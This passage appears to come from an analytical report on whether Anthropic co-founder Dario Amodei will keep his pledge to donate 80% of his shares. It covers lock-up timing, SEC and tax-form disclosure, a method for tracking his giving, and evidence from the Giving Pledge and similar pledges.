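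The May date matters more. Amodei has about 237 million shares left, so 29% is about 69 million, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price and equal to roughly 36% of the shares he has pledged. If the lock-up blocks gifts as well as sales, he couldn't complete the pledge before late 2027, even if he gave away every share as soon as it was released.

Other insiders can sell much earlier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Up to 1.3 billion more shares can be sold in four stages between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shortly after the results for 2026. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the article, thinks these extra shares could push the price down. Anthropic published the schedule in advance, so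 buyers may already have allowed for it, but if Kramer is right, Amodei's shares could be worth less by the time he can give them.

### Could he give shares during the lock-up?

Lock-up agreements commonly let an insider give shares to relatives or charities if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. Press reports on Anthropic's prospectus don't make clear whether the founders have this exception.

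The closest evidence is an ABC News report that many employees cannot "sell or gift" most of their shares until spring 2027. This suggests Anthropic restricted gifts by its staff, but it is weak evidence about the founders' terms. Employees' restrictions often come from a promise to the company in their stock agreements, called a market standoff, while founders usually sign a separate agreement with the banks. The report is also short and could have left out an exception.

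If the founders have the exception, Amodei could give away all 192.5 million pledged shares now. The recipient would have to hold them until the lock-up released them, so working charities would gain little at first, but he couldn't take the shares back. Without the exception, he can't make such a gift unless the banks release him early, which they can normally do.

Even with an exception, he would have reasons to wait, since a sponsor might not want shares it can't sell and the restriction could reduce his tax deduction. If he gives nothing before mid-May 2027, outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing about his intentions. Giving nothing from May to November would be slightly more informative, because he could then give tens of millions of shares. After November 2027 the lock-up would no longer explain a delay, although he might still be choosing causes or setting up a foundation.

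### What a Form 4 shows

Directors and senior officers of a listed company report changes in their shareholdings to the SEC on Form 4, which anyone can read free on the agency's website. They used to be able to wait until 45 days after the company's financial year ended to report gifts, but since February 2023 they have had to report them within two business days. The SEC shortened the deadline partly because it worried that insiders were timing, or even backdating, gifts to claim larger tax deductions.

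*SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), filed by Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, shows how much detail to expect. It reports that on Friday 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each. He sold the same number that day for about $75 million, 564,000 of them at an average of about $90 and the rest at about $92. His representative signed the form the following Tuesday, two business days after the trades. The form also lists the 2,016,100 shares and stock units he still held directly, and an option on another 1.5 million shares in a trust he controls.

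If Amodei gave shares, his form would also show the date, the number of shares and his remaining holding, but with the code G for a gift where Rao's has S for a sale, and a price of zero. A reader could estimate the gift's value from the market price that day. The form also has a box for transactions that an insider arranged in advance under a written trading plan, so outsiders might learn that he had scheduled a gift months earlier.

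Amodei would not have to name the recipient on the form. Donors often add a footnote saying that the shares went to a charity or a donor-advised fund. Without one, a reader couldn't be sure that a gift of 10 million shares had anything to do with the pledge, because code G also covers gifts to relatives.

If Amodei moved shares into a trust or company that he owned and controlled, he would normally still list them as his, just as the option in Rao's trust is listed as Rao's. This helps outsiders tell a philanthropic LLC from a completed gift.

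These reports may cover only two of the seven founders. Novaknown counts eight officers and directors who must report their trades, and Dario and Daniela Amodei are the only founders it names among them. If the other five are outside that group, they can give away shares without filing a Form 4.

The yearly ownership table might not list all seven founders. A company generally has to list its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and each founder has only about 3% of the Class A shares. Anthropic might list all seven anyway because of their part in the Founder LLC. If it doesn't, outsiders could lose track of five pledges worth about $80 billion at the offer price. If Amodei left both the board and his job, his own reports would also stop after a short period.

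### Where the trail ends

Suppose Amodei gives 60 million shares to a donor-advised fund in June 2027, and a year later the fund's sponsor grants $50 million to a malaria charity on his advice. The Form 4 shows that he transferred 60 million shares. The sponsor's tax return, Form 990, lists the $50 million among its other grants, but neither form connects that grant to his gift.

The sponsor's return gives only combined totals for its donor-advised funds, and the public copy omits donors' names. A gift of several billion dollars might show up as a jump in the contributions the sponsor received that year, but the grants made from it would be mixed with those of thousands of other donors.

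A sale notice called Form 144 can also sometimes identify the sponsor. A charity may have to file one if it sells stock soon after an insider donated it, and the form lists who gave the shares and when. If a sponsor filed one naming Amodei, outsiders would know that it had received his shares, but not where it sent the proceeds.

Gifts through a private foundation are much easier to trace. The foundation's tax return, Form 990-PF, lists its large donors and the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant. If Amodei gave the same 60 million shares to a foundation, a reader could match the gift on his Form 4 to the foundation's accounts and then follow the $50 million to the malaria charity. If the foundation passed money to a donor-advised fund, though, the reader could trace that money only as far as the fund.

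A foundation whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file these returns, and can extend that to November. A grant made in June 2027 might therefore not become public until November 2028. By then Amodei could have made several more gifts, all of them already public on Form 4.

He is free to publish more than the law requires. He could name each recipient in a footnote to his Form 4, or release a yearly list of the grants he recommended. Charities can also name him as the donor if he agrees. A donor who wanted to reassure the public could do this easily, though some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as avoiding a flood of requests.

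### A simple test

From 2027, anyone can work out the fraction of his shares Amodei has given by dividing the number he has given since the IPO by the number he held at the IPO. The prospectus lists his starting holding, about 240 million shares, and his Form 4s list the shares he has since given and sold.

Here is an example for the end of 2030, with invented gifts and sales:

| | Shares |
|---|---|
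| Held at the IPO | 240 million |
| Given since | 120 million |
| Sold since, including in the IPO | 30 million |
| Still held | 90 million |
| Fraction given | 120 ÷ 240 = 50% |

Eighty percent of 240 million shares is 192 million, so he would have 72 million still to give. He would hold 90 million, enough to keep the pledge in full. The filing doesn't establish which total the 80% is measured from. If sold shares don't count, the fraction given rises to 120 million out of 210 million, or 57%. The original holding is the easier base to use because it doesn't change each time he sells.

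Sales are worth watching as closely as gifts. If Amodei had sold 60 million shares in this example, he would have 60 million left and couldn't reach 192 million with the stock he had. Once he has sold more than 20% of his original holding, he can no longer give away 80% of it without buying shares. That 20% is about 48 million shares, and he sold 3.4 million in the offering. Selling more than 48 million wouldn't prove that he had broken the pledge, because he could give cash from the sales, but it would be a good reason to ask him about it.

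If Anthropic splits its stock, the earlier share counts have to be adjusted in proportion. Shares from new pay awards should go in a separate column, because including them would make it look as though he has given less of his original stake. The 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds listed beside his name should be counted only if it turns out that he gave them.

The test measures what Amodei has parted with, so a gift to a donor-advised fund would count in full before working charities had received any of it. It also misses any cash he donates and anything he leaves in his will. A low result in 2030 would therefore be much weaker evidence against him than a high result would be in his favour.

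### Gifts since the listing

It is unclear whether Amodei or any other founder has completed a gift since Anthropic listed. The closest evidence is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement on 20 November that an Anthropic founder would donate to Trump Accounts. He said the gift would be large, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026), but he did not give the founder's name or the amount, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

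The donor will probably use cash from the share sale, because the founders' remaining shares are locked up. Marsden (2026), in *Trump Accounts update*, reports that the investor Neil Mehta and his wife gave the programme $6 million in November, about $100 for each of 60,000 children in San Francisco. The money will go into funds that track the S&P 500, so donated Anthropic stock would presumably need to be sold first.

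Founders, including Amodei, don't have to report cash gifts on Form 4, and a cash gift would not change the fraction in the test. If a founder gave shares before mid-May 2027, the gift would show that the lock-up allows at least some donations.

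## How do observers read the pledge, and how have similar pledges been kept?

Commentators disagree more about what Amodei will do than about what the pledge says. Some scholars of philanthropy think AI founders may give faster than earlier tycoons did. Sceptics reply that very rich people who make such promises usually fall short. Their best evidence is the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died by mid-2025, only eight had done so. This record is a reason for doubt, but Amodei's pledge is easier to keep because it covers shares rather than wealth.

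### What the sceptics argue

Canelakes calls the founders' pledge the least certain of Anthropic's charitable channels, because it isn't binding and nobody knows when the gifts will come or who will get them. The founders would also lose very little influence over the company by giving.

Other writers question the motive. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, calls giving by AI companies "a form of reputation management" because he says they expect to put many people out of work and want to reduce the resulting anger. He was writing about Anthropic's company fund and a promise by Elon Musk, but the argument also fits the founders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* makes a milder version of the argument, calling the founders' giving "social insurance" that is both moral and strategic.

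A selfish motive wouldn't necessarily make the gifts less likely. If Amodei wants to protect his reputation, he has a reason to give for as long as the public is angry about AI. But a donor gets much of the goodwill when he announces a pledge, before it costs him anything.

According to Fortune (2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough to support everyone affected by the technology. Amodei would probably agree, since he wrote in January that the problem will ultimately need government action.

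Some sceptics base their doubts on how often people keep promises of this kind. One has offered to bet at even odds that Amodei will give less than $1 billion before June 2027. Only money he had transferred would count, but it could go to any American charity, which would include the sponsor of a donor-advised fund.

The bet is a poor test of Amodei's intentions. At the offer price, $1 billion is about 12 million shares, or 5% of his holding. He received only about $280 million before tax from the share sale, and the first large block of his remaining shares is released from the lock-up around 17 May 2027. Unless the lock-up lets him give away restricted shares, he would then have about two weeks to make the gift. The sceptic could easily win even if Amodei meant to give everything away by 2030. A bet on whether the seven founders together give more than $1 billion before 2030 would be more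 informative, although that sum is less than 1% of what they have pledged.

### What the optimists argue

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, says in ABC News' coverage of the listing that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise, which should make its owners give more urgently. But he thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

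His phrase echoes the novelist MacKenzie Scott, who received $38 billion in her divorce from Amazon's founder and promised in 2019 to keep giving "until the safe is empty". *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) puts her giving at almost $19 billion by December 2024 and her remaining wealth at $24 billion. Scott is one of the fastest-giving large donors alive, but by then, more than five years after her promise, she still had more than half of her fortune. She gave another $7.2 billion in 2025, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026).

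Urgency could also work against the pledge. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years might give quickly, or might save his money for what he thinks is the decisive moment.

Michael Moody, who teaches philanthropic studies at Indiana University, said that Anthropic's giving "might be one of the biggest stories in corporate philanthropy ever". The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), which quotes him, counts the founders' pledges together with the company's fund and matching programme, so a large part of the giving it describes can still be revoked. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in philanthropy, about 6% of what Americans gave in 2025. Her estimate is for intended giving, and donors may not give everything they intend to.

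Kumar Garg warns that large sums are hard to deploy. This affects how quickly the money is used more than whether Amodei keeps his pledge, since a gift to a foundation would count toward it immediately. But if Amodei wants to choose the final recipients before he gives away the stock, he could take many years, which would give him more time to change his mind.

### Is there a case for keeping it revocable?

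In his January essay, Amodei defended philanthropy against cynics but didn't discuss whether a donor should be free to withdraw. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) comes closer, explaining that the company made its own fund an LLC to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". It also suggests that AI's effects on jobs may call for bolder approaches than the company has tried so far.

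A similar argument could apply to a personal pledge, but it is only a reason to let Amodei change the recipient, not to let him keep the shares. A donor-advised fund would also let him change the recipient.

Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says the trade-off of the company fund's structure is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". The founders' pledge has much the same trade-off, except that the decisions stay with each founder.

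A better defence of revocable pledges is that people may be more willing to make them, and that some good comes of them. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, examined why charities accept pledges that donors often break. They found, in theory and in an experiment, that letting people pledge sorts donors by their motives. A charity can then thank those who chose to pledge, and doing so significantly reduced how often they broke their pledges.

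On this account, a revocable pledge is at least mild evidence that someone wants to give, and public gratitude may help them follow through. We can't infer from the experiment how large either effect would be for someone deciding what to do with $16 billion.

### The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to promise publicly to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Each signer writes an open letter explaining why. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed. The promise isn't legally binding and has no deadline before death, and signers choose their own causes. The organisers don't track how much each signer has given.

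Collins and colleagues at the Institute for Policy Studies tried to do so. They aren't neutral, because they favour higher taxes on large fortunes and Chuck Collins gave away his own inheritance. But they explained their method and published their data.

They focused on the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010 and on the 22 American signers from any year who had since died. For each, they estimated total charitable giving and divided it by the sum of that giving and remaining wealth. A signer who reached 50% had kept the pledge. Gifts to a signer's own foundation counted in full, even if the foundation hadn't yet spent the money.

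Of the original 57, 43 were still alive (counting a couple if either partner was), and 32 of those were still billionaires. Only one couple among the 32, Laura and John Arnold, had given at least half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62% of the combined amount. On average, the 32 had given 17.8%.

The signers who had died did better, with eight of the 22 having given away at least half their wealth and an average of 43%. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) lists the eight, including the hotel heir Barron Hilton, the oil investor Boone Pickens and the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney. Only Feeney gave away his entire fortune, about $8 billion, while alive. Thirteen fell short, though some of their estates were still unsettled, and the study doesn't account for the remaining one.

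Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, reported these results under a headline saying that only nine of the 256 signers had followed through. The nine are the Arnolds and the eight dead signers. But Collins and colleagues didn't score all 256, so the headline treats every signer they left out, including Scott, as a failure. The success rate depends heavily on who is counted:

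| Signers counted | Kept the pledge | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 256, as in the headline | 9 | 4% |
| The 32 living billionaires from 2010 and the 22 dead signers | 9 of 54 | 17% |
| All 43 living signers from 2010 and the 22 dead, with seven more successes | 16 of 65 | 25% |
| The 22 dead signers only | 8 | 36% |

The seven extra successes are a high guess. Eleven of the original signers are no longer billionaires, and Collins and colleagues think seven of them dropped off the list largely because they gave so much away. The study scored only people who were still billionaires, so it left out some of the most generous signers, such as David and Barbara Green, who gave away ownership of their retail chain, Hobby Lobby. Others among the seven, though, started with just over $1 billion and may have given away far less than half.

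The 36% figure for signers who have died is the most useful one for a promise with no deadline before death, because living signers still have time to give. It is shaky, though, because it is based on 22 people and the study has some errors. For example, the study puts the dead signers' combined wealth at $43.4 billion, but puts the wealth of just the 14 who signed in 2010 at $59 billion.

### Why signers fall short

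The main reason is that their fortunes grew faster than they gave. The 32 living billionaires were 283% richer than when they signed. Collins and colleagues describe this as growth of almost 19% a year, but they seem to have divided the total by 15 years; the compound rate is about 9.4%. Even at that rate, a signer has to give away more than 9% of their fortune each year to stop it from growing. "That's not the fault of the billionaires," Collins told the Chronicle, blaming the way the economy works.

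Growth in asset values also distorts the score, because the study generally counts a gift at its value when given and the remaining fortune at today's value. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put about $34 million, mostly in shares of companies such as Amazon and Google, into their foundation between 2001 and 2016. The shares rose so much that the foundation has since granted about $583 million. By the study's measure, the Doerrs gave their foundation only 0.3% of their wealth.

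Buffett's case is more relevant to Amodei. In 2006 he set aside 83% of his wealth, in shares of his company Berkshire Hathaway, and began giving away 5% of the remaining set-aside shares each year. By 2024 that schedule alone would have given away slightly over half of the shares he started with. But the company's value rose so much that he still had $162 billion, so his $55 billion of gifts comes to only 25% under the study's formula.

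Collins and colleagues might fairly reply that Buffett is still one of the richest people alive, and that they designed their formula to measure whether large fortunes are shrinking. The formula is much less useful for judging whether someone has given away a promised fraction of his shares.

### The organisers' objections

The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the study relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint about foundations seems wrong, because such gifts make up about 80% of the $206 billion the study credits to the original signers. The Arnolds passed the test mostly through gifts to their own foundation.

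The complaint about incomplete data is stronger. Collins and colleagues found only $5 billion of gifts to donor-advised funds, a total they call certainly too low. Giving through LLCs is also hard to trace, and some signers prefer to stay anonymous. Some signers may therefore have given much more than the study shows, but hidden gifts are unlikely to raise the average living signer's giving from 18% to 50%.

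In March 2026 Taryn Jensen, who was running the Giving Pledge, told Angelo that many signers had already met their commitments. She may be right, but the organisation doesn't track signers' giving, so it has no count of its own to compare with the study.

Signing the Giving Pledge may also have little to do with how much people give. Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, reports that the investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his net worth, compared with 30% for Buffett, who helped found the pledge.

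### Smaller pledges

Giving What We Can has better data on a smaller pledge, in which members promise to give at least 10% of their income each year until they retire. Many members record their donations on its website. In an evaluation covering 2023 and 2024, the organization found that about 59% of members had recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30% were still recording donations five years after they pledged.

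Members don't have to record their gifts, so the true rate is higher than 30%, but probably not by much. When the organisation surveyed members who had stopped recording gifts, it found no clear sign that most of them were still giving. It also estimated that total donations were only 1.14 times the recorded amount.

The average fell because some members stopped giving entirely, while those who continued gave about as much as before. Giving What We Can is therefore probably a poor guide to whether Amodei will keep his pledge. Its members have to renew their decision every year, often through job changes, children and mortgages. He could fulfil his pledge with a single transfer, and at the offer price he would still have $4 billion. Members with high incomes are also much more likely to keep the pledge. But the data do suggest a risk in spreading his gifts over decades, because he would have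 to make the same decision many times.

Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* reports that the group's members have pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated more than $1.5 billion, or about 13%. Their situation is closer to Amodei's because they are company founders. But their binding pledges fall due only when they sell their shares, so the 13% mainly reflects how many have sold and doesn't show how many broke their pledges.

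### Which comparison fits Amodei?

The dead signers of the Giving Pledge are probably the best large group to use as a starting point for comparison, since they were also very rich and made a public promise with no deadline before death. Amodei's promise is harder to keep in one respect. He has to give 80% instead of 50%, so the Arnolds' 62% would not be enough.

Amodei's pledge is easier to keep in another way. If Anthropic's share price rises tenfold, 80% of his shares is still the same number of shares, so he doesn't have to give any faster to keep up. Many signers of the Giving Pledge fell behind because their wealth grew faster than they gave it away. Amodei would have that problem only if he gave fixed sums of money or sold his shares before giving.

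If Amodei gives all 192.5 million pledged shares at $83, he will have given $16 billion. If the price then rises to $830, the 48 million shares he keeps will be worth about $40 billion. He will have fulfilled his pledge, but Collins and colleagues would count him as having failed, because under their formula he would have given only 29% of his wealth.

The film director George Lucas's giving shows how the two measures can differ. When he sold Lucasfilm to Disney in 2012 for $4.05 billion, he pledged the proceeds to his education foundation. Collins and colleagues estimate that he and his wife, the businesswoman Mellody Hobson, have given $3.6 billion since they signed the Giving Pledge, most of it to that foundation. Their giving equals nearly 90% of the sale price. But they are still worth $4.7 billion, so they have given only about 43% of their wealth and haven't kept the Giving Pledge.

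An older example is Andrew Carnegie, who wrote in an 1889 essay that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced". Most of his money was then in steel businesses that he didn't sell until 1901. No one could have held him to the essay, but by his death in 1919 he had given away most of his fortune.

Lucas, Buffett and Carnegie show that people can largely keep such promises, but not how often they do, because donors who quietly dropped similar plans are much harder to find.

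A reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a one-in-three chance that Amodei will give away half of his stake by the end of his life, and a lower chance that he will give away the full 80%. His promise of shares instead of wealth should raise both estimates, perhaps by a lot. So should his early interest in charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) mentions a 2010 guest post by Amodei on the blog of GiveWell, which researches charities, about a donation he had made in 2009, when he was still a student and long before he was wealthy.

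Charities may care more about how much he gives than about whether he reaches exactly 80%. The table applies the fractions from the study to his holding of 240.6 million shares:

| If he gives the same fraction as | Fraction | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| The average living billionaire who signed in 2010 | 17.8% | $3.6 billion |
| The average dead signer | 43% | $8.6 billion |
| Laura and John Arnold | 62% | $12.4 billion |
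| His own pledge | 80% | $16.0 billion |

If Amodei kept his pledge only as well as the average deceased signer did, he would break it by a wide margin but still give about as much as Feeney.

### Can reputation enforce the pledge?

No one can sue Amodei to enforce the pledge, so the main outside pressure on him is what people would think of him if he kept the money. That pressure works only if people can tell he has broken the pledge and he cares what they think.

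The missing deadline makes a breach very hard to identify. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. By mid-2025 he had given slightly over $1 billion, less than 1% of his $162 billion fortune. He could still leave the money to charity in his will, so he hasn't broken the pledge, though critics can call him slow.

Even a donor who gives steadily may not finish. If Amodei copied Buffett and gave away 5% of his remaining pledged shares every year, then after 20 years he would have given 64% of them, or about half of his original holding. If he instead gave 5% of the original pledged amount each year, or about 9.6 million shares, he would finish in 20 years.

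Backing out of a pledge may also be drawing less disapproval among billionaires. The investor Peter Thiel calls the Giving Pledge a "fake Boomer club" and says that most of the signers he has talked to regret joining. Shibu (2026) reports in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* that Thiel has urged about a dozen signers to withdraw. Angelo reports that 57 Americans signed in 2010, but only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The economist Cowen (2026) described the withdrawals as good news, but Buffett calls the pledge "quite a success" and still recruits for it.

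A founder who wanted to keep his shares could now find prominent people who approve. Keeping them would be more awkward for Amodei than for most founders, because he attacked this kind of cynicism about philanthropy in the essay where he announced his pledge. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also pledged shares, and some might leave if he changed his mind.

Public attention could discourage him too. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, searched out the GiveWell post and attacked Amodei for writing that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Comparisons like this are common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Several of Anthropic's founders have had close ties to the movement. If every gift invites such attacks, Amodei might prefer to give anonymously through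 a donor-advised fund, or to wait.

The volatile share price is probably a smaller obstacle. A fall would reduce what charities receive, but it wouldn't make the pledge unaffordable. Even if the stock fell 90% below its offer price, the 20% Amodei plans to keep would be worth about $400 million. A change of view is more likely to stop him than a shortage of money. He might decide he could do more good by investing in companies, funding political work or keeping the shares for a later emergency, and any of these could seem to him consistent with the reasons he gave in January.

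The other six founders may have the most influence on what Amodei does. If each of the seven had an independent 36% chance of keeping the pledge, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would keep it. Their chances aren't independent, though, because they work together, own the same stock and have probably discussed their plans. A large gift by one of them after May 2027 would make it much harder for the others to explain why they were waiting, and each will find it easier to delay if none of them gives.
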